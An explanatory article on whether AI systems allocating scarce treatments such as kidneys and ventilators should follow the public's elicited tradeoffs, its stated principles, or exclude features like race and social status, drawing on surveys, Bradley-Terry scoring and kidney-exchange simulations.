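# Should AI systems follow public choices about patient features that people say should not matter?

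## Scarce treatments, patient features and the question for AI

When a treatment is scarce, somebody has to decide which patients go without it. Researchers have surveyed the public about these decisions, and some have proposed building the answers into AI systems. In a typical question, two patients need a kidney, only one is available, and respondents say who should get it. For example, patient A is 32, had two alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis and has nobody to support, while patient B is 55, did not drink and has two children at home.

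McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, used questions of this form, which researchers call pairwise comparisons. They told participants that the operation almost always succeeds, and that the patient who doesn't get it stays on dialysis (treatment by a machine that does the work of failed kidneys) and will probably die within a year. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put similar questions to language models. Both patients are eligible and the operation would probably save either of them, so medicine alone cannot settle the case. Whoever answers has to decide whether 23 years of age outweigh two children, and whether the drinking should count at all.

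Choices like this arise because there are too few kidneys for the patients who need them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) report in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for one. Waste adds to the shortage. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* that nearly 30% of the kidneys American surgeons recovered from dead donors in 2023 never reached a patient, often because the organ deteriorated during the search for somebody to accept it. Using all 8,418 of those kidneys would have shortened the waiting list but not cleared it. Intensive-care beds and ventilators also run short when an epidemic fills hospitals.

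### Allocation principles

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that no medical criterion is free of values, so even giving the kidney to the patient with the greater medical need involves a value judgement. A doctor can estimate how many years A would gain from the transplant, but someone still has to decide how much those years should count. The paper sorts eight simple principles into four groups according to the value behind each. The table shows how the principles apply to the two patients above.

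| Value | Principle | Whom it favours in the opening case | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Neither | Include |
| | First come, first served | Whoever joined the list earlier | Exclude |
| Favouring the worst off | Sickest first | Whoever is nearer death | Exclude |
| | Youngest first | A | Include |
| Producing the most benefit | Most lives saved | Neither, as one life is at stake either way | Include |
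| | Prognosis, or most years of life | Probably A, unless the drinking did lasting damage | Include |
| Social usefulness | Instrumental value (future usefulness) | B, if raising children counts as useful | Include only in some public health emergencies |
| | Reciprocity (past service or sacrifice) | B, if sobriety earns credit | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

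The verdicts depend on whether a principle is insufficient or flawed. A lottery is insufficient because it ignores whether a patient stands to gain 40 years or four months, but it brings in nothing irrelevant, so it can be combined with other principles. First come, first served is flawed in practice because wealthy and well-connected people get to the front of queues. Sickest first fares worst, in their view, because if organs are always scarce, giving one to today's most urgent patient denies it to someone in slower decline who will be just as ill later.

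Persad and colleagues combine youngest first, prognosis, most lives saved and a lottery into what they call the complete lives system, which gives people between about 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment. Patient A would get high priority under it. Having children would not raise B's priority, because social usefulness counts only in an emergency.

Committees in Seattle did the opposite in the 1960s, when they rationed the first dialysis machines partly by social worth and dependents. They favoured parents and churchgoers, and critics complained that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". Persad and colleagues side with the critics, but many ordinary people disagree, at least about parents. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*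 Many of them wanted dependents to count in a patient's favour because the transplant would then help more people.

### What people say and what they choose

A *feature* is a fact about a person that a decision could take into account, such as age, drinking, having children to support, race, income or the colour of a shirt. A *stated principle* is what people say when asked directly whether a feature should count and in which direction. An *elicited tradeoff* is the weight a feature carries in people's choices between described cases. Researchers estimate this weight with a statistical model.

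One feature can also carry information about another, and a feature used to stand in for another is called a *proxy*. A postal code, for example, can be a proxy for race or wealth. Several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used age as a proxy for life expectancy. Their principle differs from that of someone who thinks the young are owed their turn at life, though both may give the kidney to A. We therefore can't tell from a weight on age alone which principle people were applying.

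The principles a public states can differ from the tradeoffs researchers elicit from it, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers ask 100 people about two patients who are alike except that one directs a company and the other cleans offices. When asked directly, 90 say that social status should make no difference, and the other ten say that the director should come first. The researchers also give them a *forced choice*, a question that offers no way to treat the patients alike.

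If the 90 do as they say, they have no reason to prefer either patient and split about evenly, 45 for each. The ten choose the director, who wins by 55 to 45, and nobody has been inconsistent. Now suppose that the 90 lean slightly towards the director without noticing it, so that 54 of them choose the director and 36 the cleaner. The director wins by 64 to 36, and nine of those votes come from people acting against their own principle. The lean can be seen only in the total, because even a person who ignores status has to choose someone. These numbers are made up, but researchers have found the same pattern in real answers about social status.

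The form of the question also matters. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when the survey let them. A model fitted only to the forced choices would contain a strong preference that most of those people would rather it did not act on.

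A computer program can also turn a leaning in the survey into a fixed rule. The public favored the director over the cleaner by 64 to 36, but a program that ranks patients by their estimated weights would put the director first every time the two were otherwise equal.

### Three policies for one feature

A designer who has both sets of answers can choose among three policies. *Following the elicited tradeoffs* means giving a feature the weight it had in people's choices, which puts the director first. *Deferring to the stated principles* means ignoring status, because 90 out of 100 people said it should be ignored. *Exclusion* means barring the feature whatever people choose or say, because a law, professional code or moral argument rules it out.

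The choice of policy often makes no difference. Shirt colour, for example, presumably has no effect on people's choices, people would say that it should have none, and nobody would object to excluding it. On social status, deference and exclusion give the same answer, which conflicts with people's choices. But if most people came to favour the director, a system that defers to them would do the same, while one that excludes status would still ignore it. Dependents could produce a different split. If the public says that parents should come first and chooses accordingly, following choices and deferring to principles both favour B, and only exclusion leaves the children out. Persad and colleagues would leave them out, so the dispute over this feature is between ethicists and the public, and better surveys would not resolve it.

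Deferring to people's stated principles also has a practical problem, because people usually say which way a feature should count but not how much. They may agree that age and dependents should both count without saying how to weigh a 23-year age difference against two children. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are better at naming the relevant features than at reporting how much each should weigh when they conflict, so they infer the weights from people's choices.

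Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a system along these lines. They asked one group of people which features ought to count, then asked another group to choose between patients who differed only in features the first group had approved. The system therefore relies on people's stated views to select the features and on their choices to set the weights. Race never appeared in the patient descriptions, so it could not gain a weight of its own, though Freedman and colleagues accept that subtler bias could remain. For the same reason, the choices cannot show whether people would have favoured one race.

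Once the system leaves out status, the director and the cleaner are tied, so it still needs a *decision rule*, such as a lottery or time on the waiting list, to choose between them.

### What the AI is there to do

The right policy may depend on the role that the AI plays. In some settings a program allocates the treatment, and kidney exchanges are the main example. In an exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. With many pairs, there are too many possible combinations for a person to find the best set of swaps, so programs do the matching in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and other countries. Any weight that such a program gives to a patient feature directly affects who gets a kidney. The case for excluding features that people say should not matter is strongest here, because no person makes a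 fresh decision about each recipient.

A program can make part of a decision while people make the rest. Pollack and colleagues designed a system that recommends whether a hard-to-place kidney should leave the standard order of offers, but does not choose the patient. In tests on past cases, it resolved 93.5% of the decisions and referred the rest for review. They refuse to treat the historical record as correct, because what people did may differ from what they should have done. The example of the director and the cleaner raised the same worry about the public's choices, and here it applies to those of transplant professionals.

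An AI can also advise doctors and leave the decision to them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. They propose an AI trained on hundreds of the surgeon's earlier judgments, which would predict what he would say if free of ignorance, confusion and bias. If the prediction matched his view, he could be more confident in it, and if it did not, he would have reason to stop and think.

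Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 17 similarly favoured cautious use of AI with significant human oversight. Bhat (2026) reports in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that several speakers at that meeting of clinicians and researchers also stressed oversight by clinicians. Such oversight is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a model can influence outcomes without making the final decision, by directing attention and standardising the reasons that people give. A tired surgeon with only minutes to decide would also struggle to notice that the advice favours company directors.

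An AI that only predicts what the public would choose needs to include the weight people give to status, even though excluding it may be essential in an AI that allocates treatments. Without that weight, the model would predict an even split where people in fact divide 64 to 36. The danger is that somebody might treat the prediction as a recommendation.

The surgeon's adviser falls between these roles, because it predicts a corrected judgment, and someone has to say what needs correcting. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help people apply their own standards, and they use people's stated principles to identify which influences those people regard as bias. Suppose a designer applied the same correction to the public's vote on the director and the cleaner. Correcting each vote by the voter's own standard would remove the nine stray votes but leave the director ahead by 55 to 45, since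 ten people sincerely believe that status should count. If the designer used the majority's standard instead, status would have no influence at all. A designer asked for "what the public would say without bias" would still have to choose between these standards.

### How hospitals allocate kidneys now

The survey studies are proofs of concept, and none describes current practice. Freedman and colleagues call their own system a proof of concept and do not advocate using their weights in a real kidney exchange. Even in simulation, they use the weights only to break ties between sets of swaps that would give kidneys to the same number of patients. McElfresh and colleagues say their results are not guidance for transplant policy, and Dickerson and colleagues call their study diagnostic.

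In the United States, national rules set the order in which each dead donor's kidney is offered to compatible patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wrote in 2021 that most exchanges between living donors were based on medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. Under those criteria, Patient A's youth could already have helped, but B's children would not have counted.

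The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) is revising its rules for allocating dead donors' kidneys. In 2019 it began work on a new scoring framework called continuous distribution. According to OPTN's *continuous distribution of kidneys and pancreata update*, a workgroup from its kidney and pancreas committees chose the attributes for the score and gave them preliminary values, and the project also gathered public input. OPTN's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution* describes simulations that the committees are using to refine their eventual proposals.

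## Asking the public which features should count

An allocation system can weigh only the features someone has chosen to include, and one way to choose them is to ask the public. Researchers have asked people to list features themselves, rate features on a scale, explain their views in interviews, and choose between patients who differ in one feature. Most people want race ignored, and that result is fairly consistent across methods, but different methods produce opposite results on age.

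### Blank lists

Freedman and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four features that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, and the team discarded features that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility. They then kept only the categories that more people wanted to include than to leave out. The table shows the eight that remained.

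| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour (diet, drug use and other things people can control) | 53 | 5 |
| General health (conditions outside the patient's control and unrelated to the kidneys) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (length and quality of life after surgery) | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
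| Attitude (mental readiness for surgery and recovery) | 6 | 0 |

The table leaves out race because most participants did not find it an acceptable basis for priority. Freedman and colleagues kept only the three most popular of the eight categories, because the numbers drop sharply from 44 for general health to 18 for dependents. Dependents and attitude fell off the list because few people had thought of them, even though those who brought up dependents favoured counting them by more than three to one and nobody objected to attitude.

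The instructions, however, gave age as an example of a feature that the policy might consider, and Freedman and colleagues accept that this probably led more people to name it. They had chosen age because it came up often in informal trials and already played some part in kidney policy, so they hoped the distortion would be small. They also suspect that people are less likely to name features with no obvious link to health when the question is open-ended. Only nine people said that a criminal record should count, but perhaps 30 would have agreed if asked directly.

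The same method gave similar results for ventilators. For *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues surveyed 525 UK residents in June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants listed five features that a doctor short of ventilators would be wrong to ignore and five that the doctor would be wrong to consider, and gave their reasons. The feature they most often said would be wrong to ignore was age (81%), followed by general health (73%), prospect of recovery (72%), dependents (36%) and severity of symptoms (31%). The feature they most often said would be wrong to consider was race (56%), followed by gender (45%), economic status (41%), religion and social status (24% each) and age (19%).

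The two figures for age come from separate questions, so a participant could have put age on both lists or on neither, even though the figures add up to 100. Most of the 44% who left race off the second list did not say that doctors should consider it. Only 4% of participants named race as something that should count, so at least 40% did not mention it on either list.

The researchers again used age as the example in the instructions, but this time they said that some people would include it and others would not. Ten participants refused to name any relevant feature, and five of them explained that picking one would be unfair or discriminatory. Chan and colleagues think that more people might have refused if the survey had encouraged them to consider whether any feature should matter.

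### Ratings from −3 to +3

A list of features doesn't always show whether people want each one to count for or against a patient. Someone who writes "criminal record" presumably wants it to count against a patient, but someone who writes "age" could want priority for the young or protection for the old. To find out, Chan and colleagues ran a second survey in November and December 2020, in which 505 other UK residents rated 30 features taken from the first. Each item described one difference between two patients who needed the same ventilator, for example that "the patient under consideration" was older than the other. Participants rated each difference from −3 (should count strongly against this patient) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 meaning it should not count.

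The researchers then ran two statistical tests on each feature. The first test ignored direction and used a 1 for everyone who gave the feature any weight and a 0 for everyone else. They checked whether the average differed from one half by more than chance would explain, and called the feature relevant if the average was clearly above one half, irrelevant if it was clearly below, and divisive if it was too close to tell. The second test checked whether the mean rating differed from zero, which would show that opinion leaned one way. Because testing 30 features makes a false positive more likely, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 30 and accepted only p-values below 0.0017.

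The table gives six of the features, with some shares worked out as the remainder.

| The patient... | In favour | No weight | Against | Mean rating | Does it matter? | Which way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has several dependents | 57% | 41% | 2% | +1.06 | Yes | In favour |
| is physically fit | 41% | 55% | 4% | +0.63 | Divided | In favour |
| is disabled | 37% | 43% | 20% | +0.44 | Divided | In favour |
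| is frail | 43% | 24% | 33% | +0.41 | Yes | In favour |
| is obese | 25% | 50% | 25% | +0.12 | Divided | Neither |
| has a low chance of survival | 28% | 21% | 51% | −0.21 | Yes | Neither |

Eight features came out as irrelevant in the second survey, among them being female, belonging to a racial minority, being a celebrity and having contributed to society. This matches the blank lists from the first survey. The two surveys differ widely on other features. Only 3% of the first group mentioned pregnancy, but 86% of the second group counted it in a patient's favour. For time spent waiting, the figures were 5% and 84%. Only 5% of the first group listed criminal history, while 46% of the second group counted a violent crime against a patient. This supports the suspicion of Freedman and colleagues that asking people to fill in a blank page misses views they hold about criminal records.

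Nearly everybody might therefore accept a feature that nobody mentions. Freedman and colleagues kept only the three most popular answers from their first survey. If Chan and colleagues had done the same, they would have left out pregnancy, which had the second-highest mean rating of all 30 features. A ready-made list avoids this problem only for the features researchers put on it. Vaccination, for example, is missing from the British list because no vaccine was available when the research began.

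### Why the answers on age reverse

Age was the most common answer on the blank lists in the first survey. In the second survey, however, being older had a mean rating of +0.47, slightly in the patient's favour, and only 21% of participants counted it against the patient. A designer who had read only the first survey would probably have built a system that favoured the young, while one who had read only the second would have favoured the old slightly.

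This is partly because of how the researchers counted the answers. An outside coder put "age", "younger people should get priority", and remarks about children and the elderly under the same heading. The 81% therefore includes people who may have wanted opposite things.

Many people also used age as a proxy for prognosis. When participants in the first survey explained why age mattered, 64% of the explanations were about life expectancy, recovery or quality of life, and only 7% explicitly appealed to something non-medical, such as what the patient had already contributed to society. The second survey had separate items for life expectancy and chance of survival, so someone who cared about age only as a clue to prognosis could rate those items highly and give age a zero. This would explain why age lost much of its importance, but not why the average rating favoured older patients.

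Some participants may have favoured older patients because COVID-19 was more dangerous to them. The scale may also have pushed ratings upwards. Of the 30 features, 25 had positive means, including both physical fitness and frailty, though a doctor could hardly favour the fit over the unfit and also the frail over the robust. Participants seem to have been reluctant to count a feature against a patient. Nobody rated "is younger", which might well have had a positive mean too.

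Surveys that ask about youth instead of old age give mixed results. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, asked 172 UK adults whether each of 13 factors should raise a patient's priority for a liver, lower it or make no difference. Most would give priority to younger patients. But Dieteren, van Hulsen and colleagues (2022), in *How should ICU beds be allocated during a crisis?*, found only weak support for putting younger patients first for intensive care when they surveyed 1,019 Dutch people in March 2020. Their respondents agreed most with the statement that personal characteristics should play no role at all. Asking about youth is therefore not enough to elicit a preference for the young. The treatment may also matter, since both surveys that found little support for favouring the young were about intensive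 care in a pandemic, and both let people express concern about prognosis under other items.

The proxy explanation does not easily explain the results of a survey from the same country and almost the same weeks as Chan and colleagues' blank lists. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, described pairs of patients to 763 UK residents, who could give the only ventilator to one patient in each pair or toss a coin. In three of the four pairs that differed in age, the patients were at least 16 years apart, and between 71% and 79% of participants chose the younger one, even though the researchers had told them that both patients had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy.

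If age mattered to these people only as a clue to prognosis, they had no reason left to prefer the younger patient. So either many of them think youth matters in itself, or they did not fully believe what the researchers told them about prognosis. Prognosis also made some difference, since even more people chose the younger patient when the older one was less likely to survive.

Answers about frailty reverse in the same way. When Wilkinson and colleagues offered choices between patients, 60% to 69% of people mostly picked the less frail one, but on the rating scale more people counted frailty in a patient's favour than against. Chan and colleagues accept that someone who rates frailty positively might still choose the less frail of two patients of the same age. A person rating one fact about one patient may think mainly of that patient's need, while a person choosing between two patients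 has to think about who loses. The +0.47 is therefore poor evidence that the British public wants ventilators to go to the old, and the 81% is equally poor evidence that it wants them to go to the young.

Dependents do not raise this problem, because people favoured patients with dependents under both methods, although the level of support differed. Having dependents counted in a patient's favour for 57% of the people who used the rating scale. When Wilkinson and colleagues asked participants to choose between a patient with three young children and one with no dependents, 80% chose the patient with children and 18% tossed a coin.

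### One feature, several values

Interviews that Keswani and colleagues held in 2024 show that a one-word entry on a list of features can leave out much of what people mean by it. The researchers asked each of their 20 participants to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer first asked open questions about which features should count, then raised any of nine prepared features that the participant had not mentioned, and asked for reasons.

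Most participants wanted time on the waiting list to count, for at least three reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign that the patient needed the transplant urgently. Others were thinking of the years a patient had suffered on dialysis, and still others thought it only fair to serve people in order. Suppose one patient joined the list early but started dialysis recently, while another had years of dialysis before joining. People who agree that waiting time should count would disagree about which patient should go first. Several participants gave waiting time weight only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

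Participants were divided in a similar way over drinking and smoking. Some wanted to know whether the patient would take care of the new kidney, while others thought that people who had ignored warnings should bear some of the consequences. A patient who gave up drinking ten years ago would satisfy the first group but perhaps not the second. Even people who agreed that dependents should count disagreed about how to count them. Some considered only whether a patient had any, and others gave them weight only if they were young.

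People's reasons for counting a feature determine whether a designer should keep it when better information becomes available. Eight of the 20 people used age as a proxy for life expectancy. If a system already has a good estimate of life expectancy, they have no reason to include age as well, and doing so would count life expectancy twice. Someone who believes that the young are owed their turn at life would still want age included.

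Four of the 20 participants also revised an earlier opinion during a single conversation. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should not matter, but when comparing two patient profiles, began to use those hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

### From many answers to one list

A designer could combine these answers by including every feature that most people call relevant, but a majority may still oppose each way of counting such a feature. In Chan and colleagues' second survey, 76% of participants gave frailty some weight, so this rule would include it. However, 57% did not want frailty to count in a patient's favour, and 67% did not want it to count against.

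Averaging the ratings is also a problem, because positive and negative ratings cancel out. A low chance of survival received more negative ratings than any other feature, at 51%, but 28% of people counted it in the patient's favour, which brought the mean so close to zero that the feature failed the second test. A system built on the means would give very little weight to a feature that four in five people think should count.

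The opposite happened with race. More than 75% of participants said that belonging to a racial minority should make no difference, yet the mean rating for race was +0.40, almost the same as for frailty. The remaining participants must therefore have given it an average rating above +1.6. Other surveys also find that a minority of people would take race into account. In *Race and resource allocation*, a survey of American and British adults, fewer than 15% gave priority for ventilators to patients from a racial minority. When Wilkinson and colleagues described one white British patient and one of Black Caribbean background, 66% of participants tossed a coin, 18% chose the white patient and 16% chose the Black patient. The last two groups were close enough in size that their preferences nearly cancelled out, unlike the ratings on Chan and colleagues' scale.

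A designer who turned the averages into weights would therefore give racial minorities a priority that three-quarters of the public had rejected. The designer could avoid this by first asking whether most people want a feature to count, and looking at the average only if they do. This check does not help with frailty, because people agree that it matters but disagree about whether it should raise or lower a patient's priority.

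More careful thought might settle some of these disagreements. In *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023) distinguish unreflective judgements from considered ones, which people hold with confidence and knowing the relevant facts. They point out that Chan and colleagues took no steps to collect considered judgements. Chan and colleagues list the lack of discussion among their study's limitations.

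One remedy is the deliberative opinion poll, in which participants answer a survey, read arguments for and against each policy, discuss them in small groups over a long weekend and then answer again. Gustavsson and Lindblom report that participants end up better informed and that their views stop fluctuating at random. They also note that such polls are small and that only some people can spare the weekend. Deliberation could plausibly reduce the confusion about age, since much of it comes from people meaning different things by the same word. It might do less to resolve disagreement about frailty or a low chance of survival, because some people want to save whoever will benefit most and others want to help whoever is worst off, and both groups may already know the facts.

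The ratings also don't show how much each feature should count. The mean rating was +1.06 for having several dependents and +1.30 for having a long life expectancy, but participants rated each feature separately and without amounts, so we can't work out how many years of life would outweigh two children. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise say that their results show which factors people would consider but not the relative weight of those factors, because their patients differed in one respect at a time.

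The size of the difference between patients clearly matters too. When Wilkinson and colleagues described patients aged 72 and 71, 65% of participants tossed a coin, so many people who would favour a much younger patient give no weight to a single year. To find out how people trade one feature against another, researchers have to describe patients who differ in several features at once, as Freedman and colleagues did with the three categories they had kept.

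## Turning people's choices into weights

To weigh age, drinking and general health against one another, Freedman and colleagues recruited another 289 people through Mechanical Turk. Each patient in this survey was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

Three features with two versions each make eight possible patients, which can be paired in 28 ways. Every participant went through all 28 pairs in random order and picked one patient from each, which produced 8,092 choices.

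### From choices to scores

Freedman and colleagues analysed these choices with a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each profile a score so that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two scores:

chance that people choose A over B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

A patient with a score of 3 would be chosen over a patient with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 30 and 10 would give the same prediction. The researchers therefore fixed the most popular profile's score at 1.

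The paper illustrates the method with three imaginary patients. Out of 100 people, 63 prefer a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are slightly off because a's score is fixed at 1.00, leaving only two scores to adjust to fit three percentages.

The table shows the results for the real survey. Its last column comes from a second version of the model, explained below.

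| Patient | Comparisons won | Direct score | Score built from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, often drank, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, often drank, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
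| 70, often drank, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, often drank, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The young heavy drinker and the old light drinker, both otherwise healthy, have direct scores of 0.103 and 0.070. The model therefore predicts that 0.103 ÷ (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, of choices between them will favor the younger patient.

The gap between two profiles' scores reflects how predictably people choose one over the other. The top profile scores more than four times as much as the next one, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. If everybody thought one patient very slightly more deserving and chose accordingly, the ratio between the two scores would be enormous.

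### A weight for each feature

The direct scores treat the eight patients as unrelated. In the second version of the model, each unfavourable feature multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor: about 0.089 for being 70, 0.132 for frequent drinking and 0.291 for skin cancer. A 70-year-old who drank frequently but has no skin cancer scores 0.089 × 0.132, or about 0.012.

These factors depend on a correction to the table that Freedman and colleagues published. Its rows run from the most to the least popular patient, but the feature-based scores beside them appear to follow the order of the researchers' profile numbers. As printed, the table gives factors of 0.132 for cancer and 0.291 for drinking, so a 30-year-old with both should score 0.038, but the printed score is 0.089. When the scores are matched to the profile numbers, every product equals the printed score. Drinking then lowers a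 patient's score more than cancer does, which agrees with the choices people made.

Age has the smallest factor and so the largest effect, but only for the specific differences the survey tested. A 40-year age gap counted for more than the difference between one drink a month and five a day, but a ten-year gap might not have.

Features that come in amounts need a weight per unit. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of the Bradley-Terry model with such weights. The model multiplies the difference between patients A and B on each feature by that feature's weight. The sum of these products is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose A over B.

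Of the two patients from the start, A is 32 and has two drinks a day, and B is 55 and has two children. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weights are −0.05 for each year of age, −0.3 for each daily drink and +0.4 for each child. Compared with B, A gains 1.15 for being 23 years younger, loses 0.6 for the drinking and loses 0.8 for having two fewer children. The total is −0.25, which means about 44% of people would choose A. Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. In this example, one child offsets eight years of age.

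The calculation assumes that every extra year or drink counts the same. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, and half of them applied thresholds or otherwise gave some units more weight than others. Some participants ignored minor features to make a decision easier, or counted how many features favoured each patient. A model that gives every unit of a feature the same weight can predict many of these people's choices while misdescribing how they made them.

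### Conjoint analysis

*Conjoint analysis* estimates the effect of each feature from people's choices between cases that differ in several features at once. It is widely used in marketing and political science, and surveys about whom a self-driving car should spare have the same design. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto point out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* that classical survey experiments cannot identify which parts of a complicated description influence people. If a survey compares a young, sober patient with an old, heavy-drinking one, nobody can tell whether age or drinking determined people's choices. Varying age and drinking independently separates their effects.

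Their main measure is the *average marginal component effect*, the average change in a case's chance of being picked when one feature switches from one version to another. Averaging the percentages in the table gives a rough equivalent for the kidney survey. The four 30-year-olds won 69% of their comparisons and the four 70-year-olds won 31%, so being 70 rather than 30 lowered a patient's chance of being picked by about 39 percentage points. Frequent drinking lowered it by about 32 points and skin cancer by about 18.

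Such an average depends on which cases the researchers include. Under the feature-based scores, a healthy 30-year-old light drinker has a 50% chance of being chosen over an identical patient. Changing the first patient's age to 70 would cut this to 8%. Against a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, the same change would only lower the chance from 99.7% to 96%. The weight on age is the same in both cases, but the average effect of age would be larger in a survey made up mostly of close decisions than in one made up mostly of easy ones.

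### Breaking ties between kidney swaps

Freedman and colleagues put their direct scores into a program for kidney exchanges, where patients swap incompatible donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both. Either swap allows two transplants, so an ordinary program ranks the two equally.

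The adapted program first ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. Then, among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score. The researchers thought it inappropriate to use the scores to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another, because the survey had not asked people to make such choices.

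The researchers tested the ordinary and adapted programs in 20 simulations of a five-year exchange that patients and donors joined and left every day. They made half of the proposed matches fail, to imitate late medical and logistical problems. Both programs matched about 62% of pairs overall. The ordinary program matched every kind of patient at roughly that rate, while the adapted one matched the most popular profile nearly twice as often as the least popular.

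Almost all of this difference fell on pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O, the donor had type AB, or both. The public's ranking made little difference to the other pairs, which found matches at about the same high rate under either program.

The sizes of the scores hardly affected how often the program matched each kind of patient. The researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same ranking, and the results were about the same. The sizes can still change individual decisions. Suppose the program must choose between treating the most and least popular patients together and treating two patients of the second most popular kind. With the original scores, the first option wins by 1.003 to 0.472, but with the evenly spaced ones, the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases must have been too rare, or too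 evenly balanced, to affect the totals much. The exact scores would matter far more in a program that weighed the number of transplants against patients' scores.

### One set of scores or many

The model's prediction that 60% of choices will go to the younger patient is consistent both with a public in which 60% of people always favour the young and with one in which everybody wavers. People in the survey clearly disagreed, since some preferred other patients even to the most popular profile, and a single ranking always overrides their preference.

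Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, proposed a remedy using the same 289 people's choices. She estimated a bell-shaped distribution of weights across the population, including how the weights vary together, instead of a single weight for each feature. Whenever a patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the program drew a set of weights at random from this distribution and used it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney, so the weights did not represent the donor's own views. As before, the program considered only sets of swaps with the most transplants possible.

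Freedman judged the results by each recipient's place in the ranking drawn for that donation, where 1 is the best of eight. Over 50 simulations, the median of the average ranks was 3.24 with sampled weights, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 when the program treated all patients equally. All three versions matched about 62% of patients, but the version with a single set of scores almost always found a match for patients with the most popular profile, while sampling gave those with other profiles more of a chance.

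The improvement in rank comes partly from the design of the test, because Freedman judged all three programs by rankings that only the sampling program used. The method also applies every view in the population to a share of the decisions, whatever the view's merits. If a tenth of the public wanted company directors to come first, a program that sampled public opinion accurately would act on that preference in about one donation in ten.

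### Asking the same question again

People disagree with each other, and they also change their own answers. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second, leaving out anyone who answered fewer than 300 questions.

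Stability is the share of times a person picked the patient they picked more often, so it can't be lower than 50%. In the second study, stability was above 99% on the three comparisons where nearly everybody agreed. It was between 86% and 88% on the three that divided people, so participants departed from their usual answer about one time in eight. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

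People changed their answers most when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. A Bradley-Terry model would predict this, because it gives near-even odds when the scores are close. Carelessness does not seem to be the cause. On the divisive comparisons, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when a window asked them to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients did not explain the changes either, since one comparison with five differences was 99% stable.

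Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models for the same person predicted the same choice. In the second study, the predictions matched on 83% of all possible comparisons, against 78% for models of two different people. Some of the mismatch comes from fitting models to only a few dozen answers. Even for a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the predictions matched only 89% of the time. The real participants were about six points below that, so they were much less inconsistent than the 83% alone suggests.

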